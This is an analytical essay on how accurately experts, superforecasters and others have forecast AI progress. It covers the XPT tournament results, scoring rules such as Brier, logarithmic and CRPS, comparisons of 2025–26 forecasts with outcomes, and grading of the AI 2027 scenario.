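The figure of 5 percent is probably too pessimistic for forecasts of arrival dates. In 2023, a question due in 2030 covered only seven of the 77 years before 2100, but it would have covered seven of the 12 years before the deadline for a forecast of AGI by 2035. Disagreements about goals and society's response also matter much less when forecasting the arrival of a capability, although deliberate slowdowns can still delay it.

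### The 2025 pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the institute ran a small survey on a subject closer to timelines. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

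The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups then said what chance they would give it if AI reached certain levels of research ability by 2027. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. They would have learned little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected it.

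METR's conclusion that the month-long projects resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration holds only if AI succeeds at them. Suppose the experts gave success a 50 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 20 percent. If each group's median is treated as one person's forecast, a failure would leave the experts at 19.5 percent and the superforecasters at 5.5, so the gap would grow from 12 points to 14. The institute's method of combining the two groups' probabilities of success gives an expected gap of about 10 points. Month-long projects would still be a much better crux than any in the 2023 study, but they would not be expected to remove most of the disagreement.

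The forecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each more than an 18 percent chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this and doubted that even AGI would overcome physical limits and human intervention so quickly.

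There were only eight experts, so replacing one or two of them could have moved the median substantially, and on several questions participants differed by factors of a hundred or more. The experts were an unusual group: all had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive and saw signs that some participants had understood the definition of acceleration differently. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that does not settle the question, because the estimate covers one company, uses a different measure and falls short of a threefold acceleration.

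## The 2022 tournament scored in 2025: how date forecasts can be checked

The best cruxes from the 2023 project won't be resolved until about 2030, but some of the same institute's earlier forecasts can already be checked. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast short-run events and the long-run dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These answers show how well the participants judged the speed of AI progress, and they make a good test case for ways of scoring date forecasts.

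### AI beat the forecasts and climate technology fell short

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group and later in mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament, reports that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

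The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are the best AI scores on benchmarks by June 2025. The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
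|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time.

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake on climate technology and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

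The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field and are more accurate only when it happens, though two fields are too few to tell. The results don't justify moving every technology forecast earlier, or trusting experts over superforecasters in general.

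Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Both methods do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the assumption of no change, but not the trend. Anyone forecasting an AI milestone should therefore at least know what date the trend implies, though that date depends on the level chosen for the milestone, as it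 does with METR's time horizons.

### Scoring one probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(f − x)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835.

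The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports f, their expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The expected score is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Without the square, someone who believed 2.3 percent would get the best expected score by answering zero, and someone who believed 60 percent by answering 100.

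The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, so on the Olympiad question the superforecasters score 3.77 and the experts 2.45. The difference of 1.32 is the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. The gold medal is therefore evidence for the experts' figure over the superforecasters' by a factor of 3.7.

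The two rules differ most on extreme forecasts. If someone had given gold a one-in-a-million chance, their Brier score would be almost exactly 1, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.955, but their logarithmic score would be 13.8. I think the logarithmic score is more useful for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, where it matters a lot whether people thought an early date was unlikely or practically impossible. Its drawback is that a single wrong forecast of 0 or 100 percent makes the score infinite.

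If AI had not won gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored better, but only by 0.02 to 0.09. They would need about twenty such small advantages to offset one surprise as large as the one they had. People who give low probabilities can therefore score slightly better than everyone else for years until a single surprise makes their record much worse.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives a more serious example. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and other forecasters put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average logarithmic score of 3.21 against the others' 2.63 (lower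 is better).

If we multiply the ratios for the four AI outcomes, they favour the experts' figures by about 65 to one. That greatly overstates the evidence, because the same advances in language models led to all four outcomes.

### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A forecast of the form "2.3 percent by July 2025" is one point on a curve. To score the whole curve, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If the milestone arrives at time y, the score is

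CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − A(t))² dt

where A(t) is 0 before y and 1 from y onwards. At every date, this takes the Brier score of the forecast that the milestone will have arrived by then, and it adds these up over all dates. The result is in years, and again lower is better. For someone who names a single date with complete certainty, it is just the number of years by which they missed.

The two lognormal forecasters from the start, who both gave a median of 2036 on 1 January 2027, would get these scores:

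| Milestone arrives at the start of | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2036 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2057 | 17.1 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

(The log score here uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the arrival date, measured per year.)

Under either rule, the narrow forecaster scores better if the milestone arrives in 2036, and the wide one scores better if it arrives in 2057. The rules rank them differently if it arrives in 2030. The narrow forecaster then gets the better CRPS, even though the wide one had thought arrival by 2030 far more likely. This is because CRPS weights every year equally, so the wide forecaster, whose long tail reaches the 2080s, loses points for every decade in which they had thought the milestone might still be missing.

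The problem gets worse for a forecaster who gives any chance of "never". If the milestone does arrive, their cumulative probability never reaches 100 percent, so the CRPS is infinite. The remedy is to stop counting at a fixed date. With a limit at the start of 2040, arrival in 2030 gives the narrow forecaster a score of 4.3 and the wide one 3.2, which is the order one would expect. But the choice of limit has changed who wins, so everyone should agree on it before seeing the result.

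These scores measure how good a forecast was, but not whether the forecaster tends to expect things too late or too early. One can check that with F(y), the cumulative probability that a forecast gave to the milestone arriving by the date it actually did. If a forecaster is well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many milestones, with a tenth below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Bunching near 0 means that the forecasts were too late, bunching near 1 that they were too early, and bunching at both ends that the distributions were too narrow.

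For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' value is about 0.02 and the experts' about 0.09. The same check works for the benchmark forecasts, using scores instead of dates. If the benchmark figures are the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened, all eight values in the table are below 0.5, and the superforecasters' are all close to or below 0.2. Four related outcomes are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but both groups appear to have underestimated the pace of progress in all four.

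### Milestones that have not arrived

The Olympiad question asked when AI would win gold, so it resolved in 2025 only because AI won. Otherwise it would still be open, and nobody would have received credit for expecting a later date. The three benchmark questions had a fixed deadline and would have resolved whatever the score. Without the Olympiad question, the average probabilities are 12.2 percent for superforecasters and 30 percent for experts. Both groups still look too pessimistic about AI progress, so including the Olympiad question did little to distort the result.

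It can do a lot of harm over many milestones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years, and another gives each of them 60 percent. After three years, one has arrived:

| Total log score | Forecaster who gave 10% | Forecaster who gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The one that arrived | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| The nine that did not | 0.95 | 8.25 |
| All ten | 3.25 | 8.76 |

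The forecaster who gave 10 percent was exactly right about how often the milestones would arrive, but someone who scored only the milestone that arrived would conclude that the other forecaster was far better. Checking where outcomes fall has the same weakness. The milestones that have arrived within three years are the early ones, so their values of F(y) will be low even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

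The solution is to keep the open cases and score each forecast on the probability that it gave to the milestone not having arrived so far. If s is the time since the forecast, the score is

−ln(1 − F(s))

This score remains valid when the milestone arrives, because the later result only adds to it. Suppose the milestone is still missing after three years but arrives during the fourth. The wide lognormal forecaster gave a 76.8 percent chance that it would not arrive in the first three years and, if it had not, an 8.1 percent chance that it would arrive in the fourth. The scores for these two forecasts are 0.26 and 2.51. They add up to 2.77, the logarithmic score for the 6.2 percent chance that the forecaster originally gave to the fourth year.

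Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They keep those patients in the analysis, because dropping them would make the treatment look deadlier than it is.

However, it can take a long time to learn from an open question which forecast is better. The tournament also asked when a single AI system would meet most of the Metaculus criteria for general AI, excluding the model car task. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 percent interval from 2035 to 2120. The median of nine AI experts was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. The question was still open in September 2025. Both groups had given less than a 5 percent chance that such a system would arrive by then, so each had a logarithmic score below about 0.05. After three years, the scores barely distinguished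 the two forecasts, even though their medians are 14 years apart.

### Forecasts of ten years or more in other fields

AI forecasts for 2040 can't be scored yet, but old forecasts about other subjects might show how accurate people can be that far ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for such evidence that turned up little. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One, made in 1964, was that automation would have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* used forecasts from public websites, but there were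 too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion.

The best evidence comes from the study by Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997 they asked small groups of forecasters, 13 and then 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about border changes and secessions. By 2022 they could score all of these forecasts:

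| Average Brier score | Nuclear, specialists | Nuclear, others | Borders, specialists | Borders, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For comparison, someone who knew in advance what share of cases would see these changes within 25 years, and gave every case that share as its probability, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. The forecasters did better without that knowledge, so forecasts 25 years ahead can be informative.

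The scores get worse over time partly because more happens in 25 years than in 5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, therefore uses a different measure, the chance that a case where the event happened had received a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For specialists on nuclear weapons, the measure fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25. For border changes, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage.

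It is unclear how far to trust this result, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. Still, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, which makes their success more impressive. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, while borders change for many local reasons.

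As with nuclear weapons, some of the inputs AI needs, such as chips and money, are easy to measure. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists knew what building them took. Nobody knows what building AGI takes, and AI has been changing much faster than the list of nuclear powers. I therefore don't expect the specialists' 25-year accuracy to carry over to forecasts of AI dates.

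### What this says about 2040 and later

The tournament's designers hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far the results haven't done so. In the results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

This doesn't prove that skill at short range is useless at long range. A score based on 38 questions, only some of them about AI, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise can hide a real correlation. The short-run questions may also have been poorly suited to telling the two sides apart, because people who expect roughly the same next three years will get similar scores even if they disagree about 2060. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI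 outcomes than about AI risk, and Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range.

Short-run results can still inform a long-run forecast more directly, as evidence about AI. Someone who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance has learned that AI is better at mathematics than they expected, and should ask whether their date for AGI depended on that expectation. Superforecasters as a group do seem to expect AGI sooner than they did. In 2022 they gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050. The superforecasters' answers in the 2026 LEAP survey imply roughly a 40 percent chance that most of the LEAP panel will agree by 2047 that AGI exists. The two surveys differ in their forecasters, judges and definitions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

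Some forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. A cumulative probability can't fall as the deadline moves later, yet in a follow-up survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and a 3 percent chance that it would do so before 2100. Hadshar reports the same reversal among the AI experts, from 15 percent to 5 percent. The medians could fall only if some respondents gave a lower probability for the later deadline, so some people must have contradicted themselves, and the forecasts are too unstable to quote to a decimal place.

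A similar check is to work out the hazard rate that a forecast implies. Tetlock and colleagues found that people tended to raise their probabilities less over longer periods than a constant yearly risk would imply. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance within 5 years and a 30 percent chance within 25. This implies an average yearly chance of about 4.4 percent for the first 5 years and less than 0.7 percent for the next 20. The forecaster may have a reason for the drop, such as expecting growth in computing power to stall around 2031. Otherwise, they probably started from the first number and didn't adjust it enough.

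The tournament also tried to reward long-run forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more when they correctly predict what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard about questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes, but it can't expose a mistake the whole group shares, such as underestimating AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. When forecasts were scored against real events in 2025, there was no such relationship between accuracy and risk estimates.

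The next large test is the tournament's question about whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. These were the median answers for that date and two later ones:

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

If he does so by 2030, the result will favour the AI experts' figure over the superforecasters' by nine to one. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' figure by less than 1.1 to one (0.99 to 0.91) and will barely test the two groups' larger disagreement about 2050.

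## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 set against what happened

The question about Bostrom may stay open until 2030, but many forecasts made in 2025 can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared such forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had done better but still expected too little, and that only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He is mostly right about AI's abilities, though the pattern in the original forecasts is less uniform.

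### Benchmarks, revenue and work

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could set his own forecasts beside those of its experts, superforecasters and members of the public:

| | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | much lower than Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
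| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for the leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | not given | 5.7% |

The forecasts in the first two rows were clear misses. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems. Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also read small gains on hard benchmarks as small progress, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as much improvement as a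 rise from 10 to 20 percent.

The time horizon forecasts are a less clear case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel made them in April and May 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded only the public's median. AI has probably passed the other two by now, because in October Todd thought 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts here, expecting an 8-hour horizon by 2028 rather than 2030. Both dates look late, since 8 hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3.1, or about ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

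The forecast for AI-assisted work may have been wrong from the start. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts eventually expected AI to assist in 18 percent of US work hours, roughly four times the level at the time, which would have been about 4.5 percent. If both figures use the same measure, the forecast of 4 percent for the end of 2025 implied no growth.

Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Forecasts of little change are easier to get right over 18 months than forecasts of a benchmark score. Still, raising economic forecasts in line with AI's benchmark scores would have made them less accurate.

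Another group did better on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and interested in AI safety, forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
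| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, which gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion from August 2024. The companies were earning about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But if respondents had tripled the year-end figure, as many might have done, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

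Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their short-term forecasts were about as accurate as those of the half who gave later dates. So two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. More than 1,000 researchers replied, and Todd reports a median date of about 2054. In the 2023 survey, the combined answer for such a problem was 27 years, or about 2050, so another year of progress had not made the forecast date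 any earlier.

Twenty-one months after the December survey, AI solved one of the seven. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof produced by an internal AI system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, in a finite time. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

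A second problem was solved in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long. A day after its release, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

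Other forecasters gave probabilities for nearby dates, though their questions were not identical:

| Forecast | Made in | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 search for cruxes | 2023 | 20% by 2030 |
| Concerned participants in the same project | 2023 | 10% by 2030 |
| LEAP experts, including cases where AI only gives substantial help | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
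| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### What an early arrival says about a median

The 2054 forecast looks absurd beside a proof from 2026, but how surprised its holders should be depends on how much probability they had placed in the first two years. For a lognormal forecast made in December 2024 with its median in the middle of 2054, the answer varies enormously with the spread:

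| Spread | Chance of arrival by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 120 million |
| 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 3% |
| 2.0 | 8% |

Someone with the narrowest of these forecasts badly overestimated how well they understood the subject, while someone with the widest had a surprise that was unusual but not extraordinary. We can't tell from the published median which of these describes the researchers.

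One early arrival is also weak evidence for one median over another if both forecasts are wide. With a spread of 1.5, a median in the middle of 2035 would have given a 12 percent chance of arrival by September 2026, so the proof favours 2035 over 2054 by only about four to one. A real forecast, from the LEAP experts, shows the same effect. Their median must have been around 2037, yet they gave only a 10 percent chance by 2027. A forecast with a median of 2054 and a spread of 1.5 gives 6 percent by the end of that year, so the two forecasts nearly agreed about arrival by then, even though the experts' median was about 17 years earlier.

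A survey with many questions should also produce a few large surprises. The 2023 wave covered 39 individual tasks, so even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about one task would be achieved within the earliest 3 percent of its forecast distribution. Picking out that task afterwards because it was the most striking would make a good survey look bad. The mathematics result is therefore not strong evidence against researchers' dates in general unless other tasks were also achieved much earlier than forecast.

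In mathematics, Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but that gap turned out to be small or short-lived. People who relied on it to forecast that automated research was decades away should move their dates earlier. This applies less to surgery or management, where no program can check an answer the way Lean checks a proof.

### Measuring reality against *AI 2027*

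Most forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred, while the scenario *AI 2027* described somewhat faster progress. Its authors have twice estimated the speed of real progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave about 65 percent in February. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent, with 75 percent as a central figure.

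The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5 percent, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's real figure at about $65 billion. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, but this had not happened.

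The method of averaging matters too. The February estimate of 58 to 66 percent came from averaging the results within each category and then across categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct signs of capability. That is a sensible reason, but the choice of method changes the result by as much as the whole change between February and August.

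Part of the rise from 65 to 75 percent came from dropping old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench had lagged badly. The rise is therefore not evidence that AI progress sped up, though dropping those predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace.

The same measurement can be graded differently depending on which version of a forecast it is compared with. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when compared with a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace when compared with the curve in their originally published graph, which contained an error.

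The authors turn the grade into a forecast by stretching the scenario's calendar. If progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it arrives in early 2028. These dates imply that the scenario placed the milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025, because 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33. The method assumes a steady pace, but in February they found that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay the start of the scenario's takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028.

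Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in August, when it moved his median for the Automated Coder only one month earlier. That caution seems right. The speed-up of AI research was then among the indicators furthest behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they judged it five months ahead of the scenario.

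Progress can be slower than in *AI 2027* and still faster than its authors expected, since Lifland's median in April 2025 for a superhuman coder was 2030. If progress continued at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, the scenario would have been too early and Lifland's median probably too late.

### How many misses make a pattern

All five typical forecasts in Todd's comparison have proved too low or soon will. That alone does not show that forecasters are biased or that every date for advanced AI should move earlier.

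If a forecaster's medians are calibrated, progress should turn out slower than the median half the time. Suppose that it really does so only 30 percent of the time, because the forecaster expects too little. We want a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated forecaster at most 5 percent of the time and catches this biased one 80 percent of the time. The number of outcomes it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.5 − 0.3)]² = 36.5

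or 37 in practice. The forecaster fails the test if progress was slower than the median in 13 or fewer of the 37 cases. Few people have that many resolved forecasts about AI.

The calculation also requires the outcomes to be independent. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming rise together when a new training method works, and revenue rises when the resulting models are useful. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, n outcomes carry about as much information as

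n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 37 outcomes are worth 37 / 11.8, or about three. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the 37 outcomes would be worth eight. Nobody has measured the right figure for AI forecasts, but questions about the same models in the same year probably have a fairly high one.

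A calibrated forecaster has a 1 in 32 chance, or 3 percent, of being too low on all five of five independent outcomes. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the chance rises to about 15 percent under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes. Counting more forecasters does not remove this correlation, because if experts, superforecasters and the public all miss FrontierMath, the three groups have shared a single surprise about AI.

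Todd's record is even less conclusive. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, both because AI did better than he expected. If these were 80 percent intervals and the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26 percent of the time.

The size of the misses strengthens the case for a real bias, though a count of forecasts that were too high or too low ignores it. A FrontierMath score of 94 percent, when most of the panel expected less than 32, is much stronger evidence than a score of 35 would have been. Similar errors in earlier periods also strengthen the case. Lifland underestimated two benchmarks in 2021–22, and in 2022 both groups in the existential risk tournament gave low probabilities to the AI results of 2025, including the Olympiad gold medal. Outcomes from separate periods are closer to independent than outcomes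 on several benchmarks in one year, although steady growth in computing power links them too.

These records make it likely that most forecasters outside the AI companies underestimated progress on tasks that are easy to check. They do not show how many years to subtract from a median forecast for general AI. Moving a forecast earlier for errors its author has already corrected would also count the same evidence twice. Todd, for example, says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

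### Choosing which forecasts to score

Todd wrote in October about several forecasts that were due in December. Before the deadline, such a forecast can be proved too low, but usually not too high. Everyone who expected a FrontierMath score below 94 percent had already missed, while Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which he suspects was too optimistic, could not yet be judged. Comparing forecasts with results before the deadline therefore turns up more that were too low than too high, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

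A single deadline can mislead in the opposite way. In *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*, Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked for the chance of a solution by that date. The median of 73 forecasters was 1 percent, and no solution came in time. Anyone scoring that question alone would have praised the doubters, but OpenAI's proof came 14 months later.

The results differ again when only the boldest claims are selected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, one of five settled forecasts had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too early, including forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People remember such claims because they are extreme,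 so their failure is weak evidence about the typical forecast. Todd suggests that company leaders' forecasts would have done fairly well if readers had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

The choice of forecaster matters a lot, even for a single quantity such as revenue. Superforecasters and *AI 2027* underestimated it, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, overestimated it. *How did Leopold do?*, a review of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, reports that he predicted revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the best figure for that date was $60 billion.

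Graders can also disagree about what happened. Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the ledger lists this as a miss. The AI Futures Project judged its own statement that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees" to be fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because neither forecast specified how many agents would be enough or what work they had to do.

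State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, takes more care than most. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next year's edition grades it and explains the grade. Of 69 predictions made since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, with most of the misses due to timing. For example, a 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model failed after a year but came true later. Because the grades are self-assigned, the report advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. The predictions also came without probabilities, so the hit rate of 48 percent can't show whether they were well calibrated. It would be excellent calibration if each prediction had been made with 48 percent confidence, but poor if the confidence had been 80 percent.

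State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes checkable forecasts for the coming year. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. The threshold and deadline are clear, though someone would still have to decide which agent and which tasks count.

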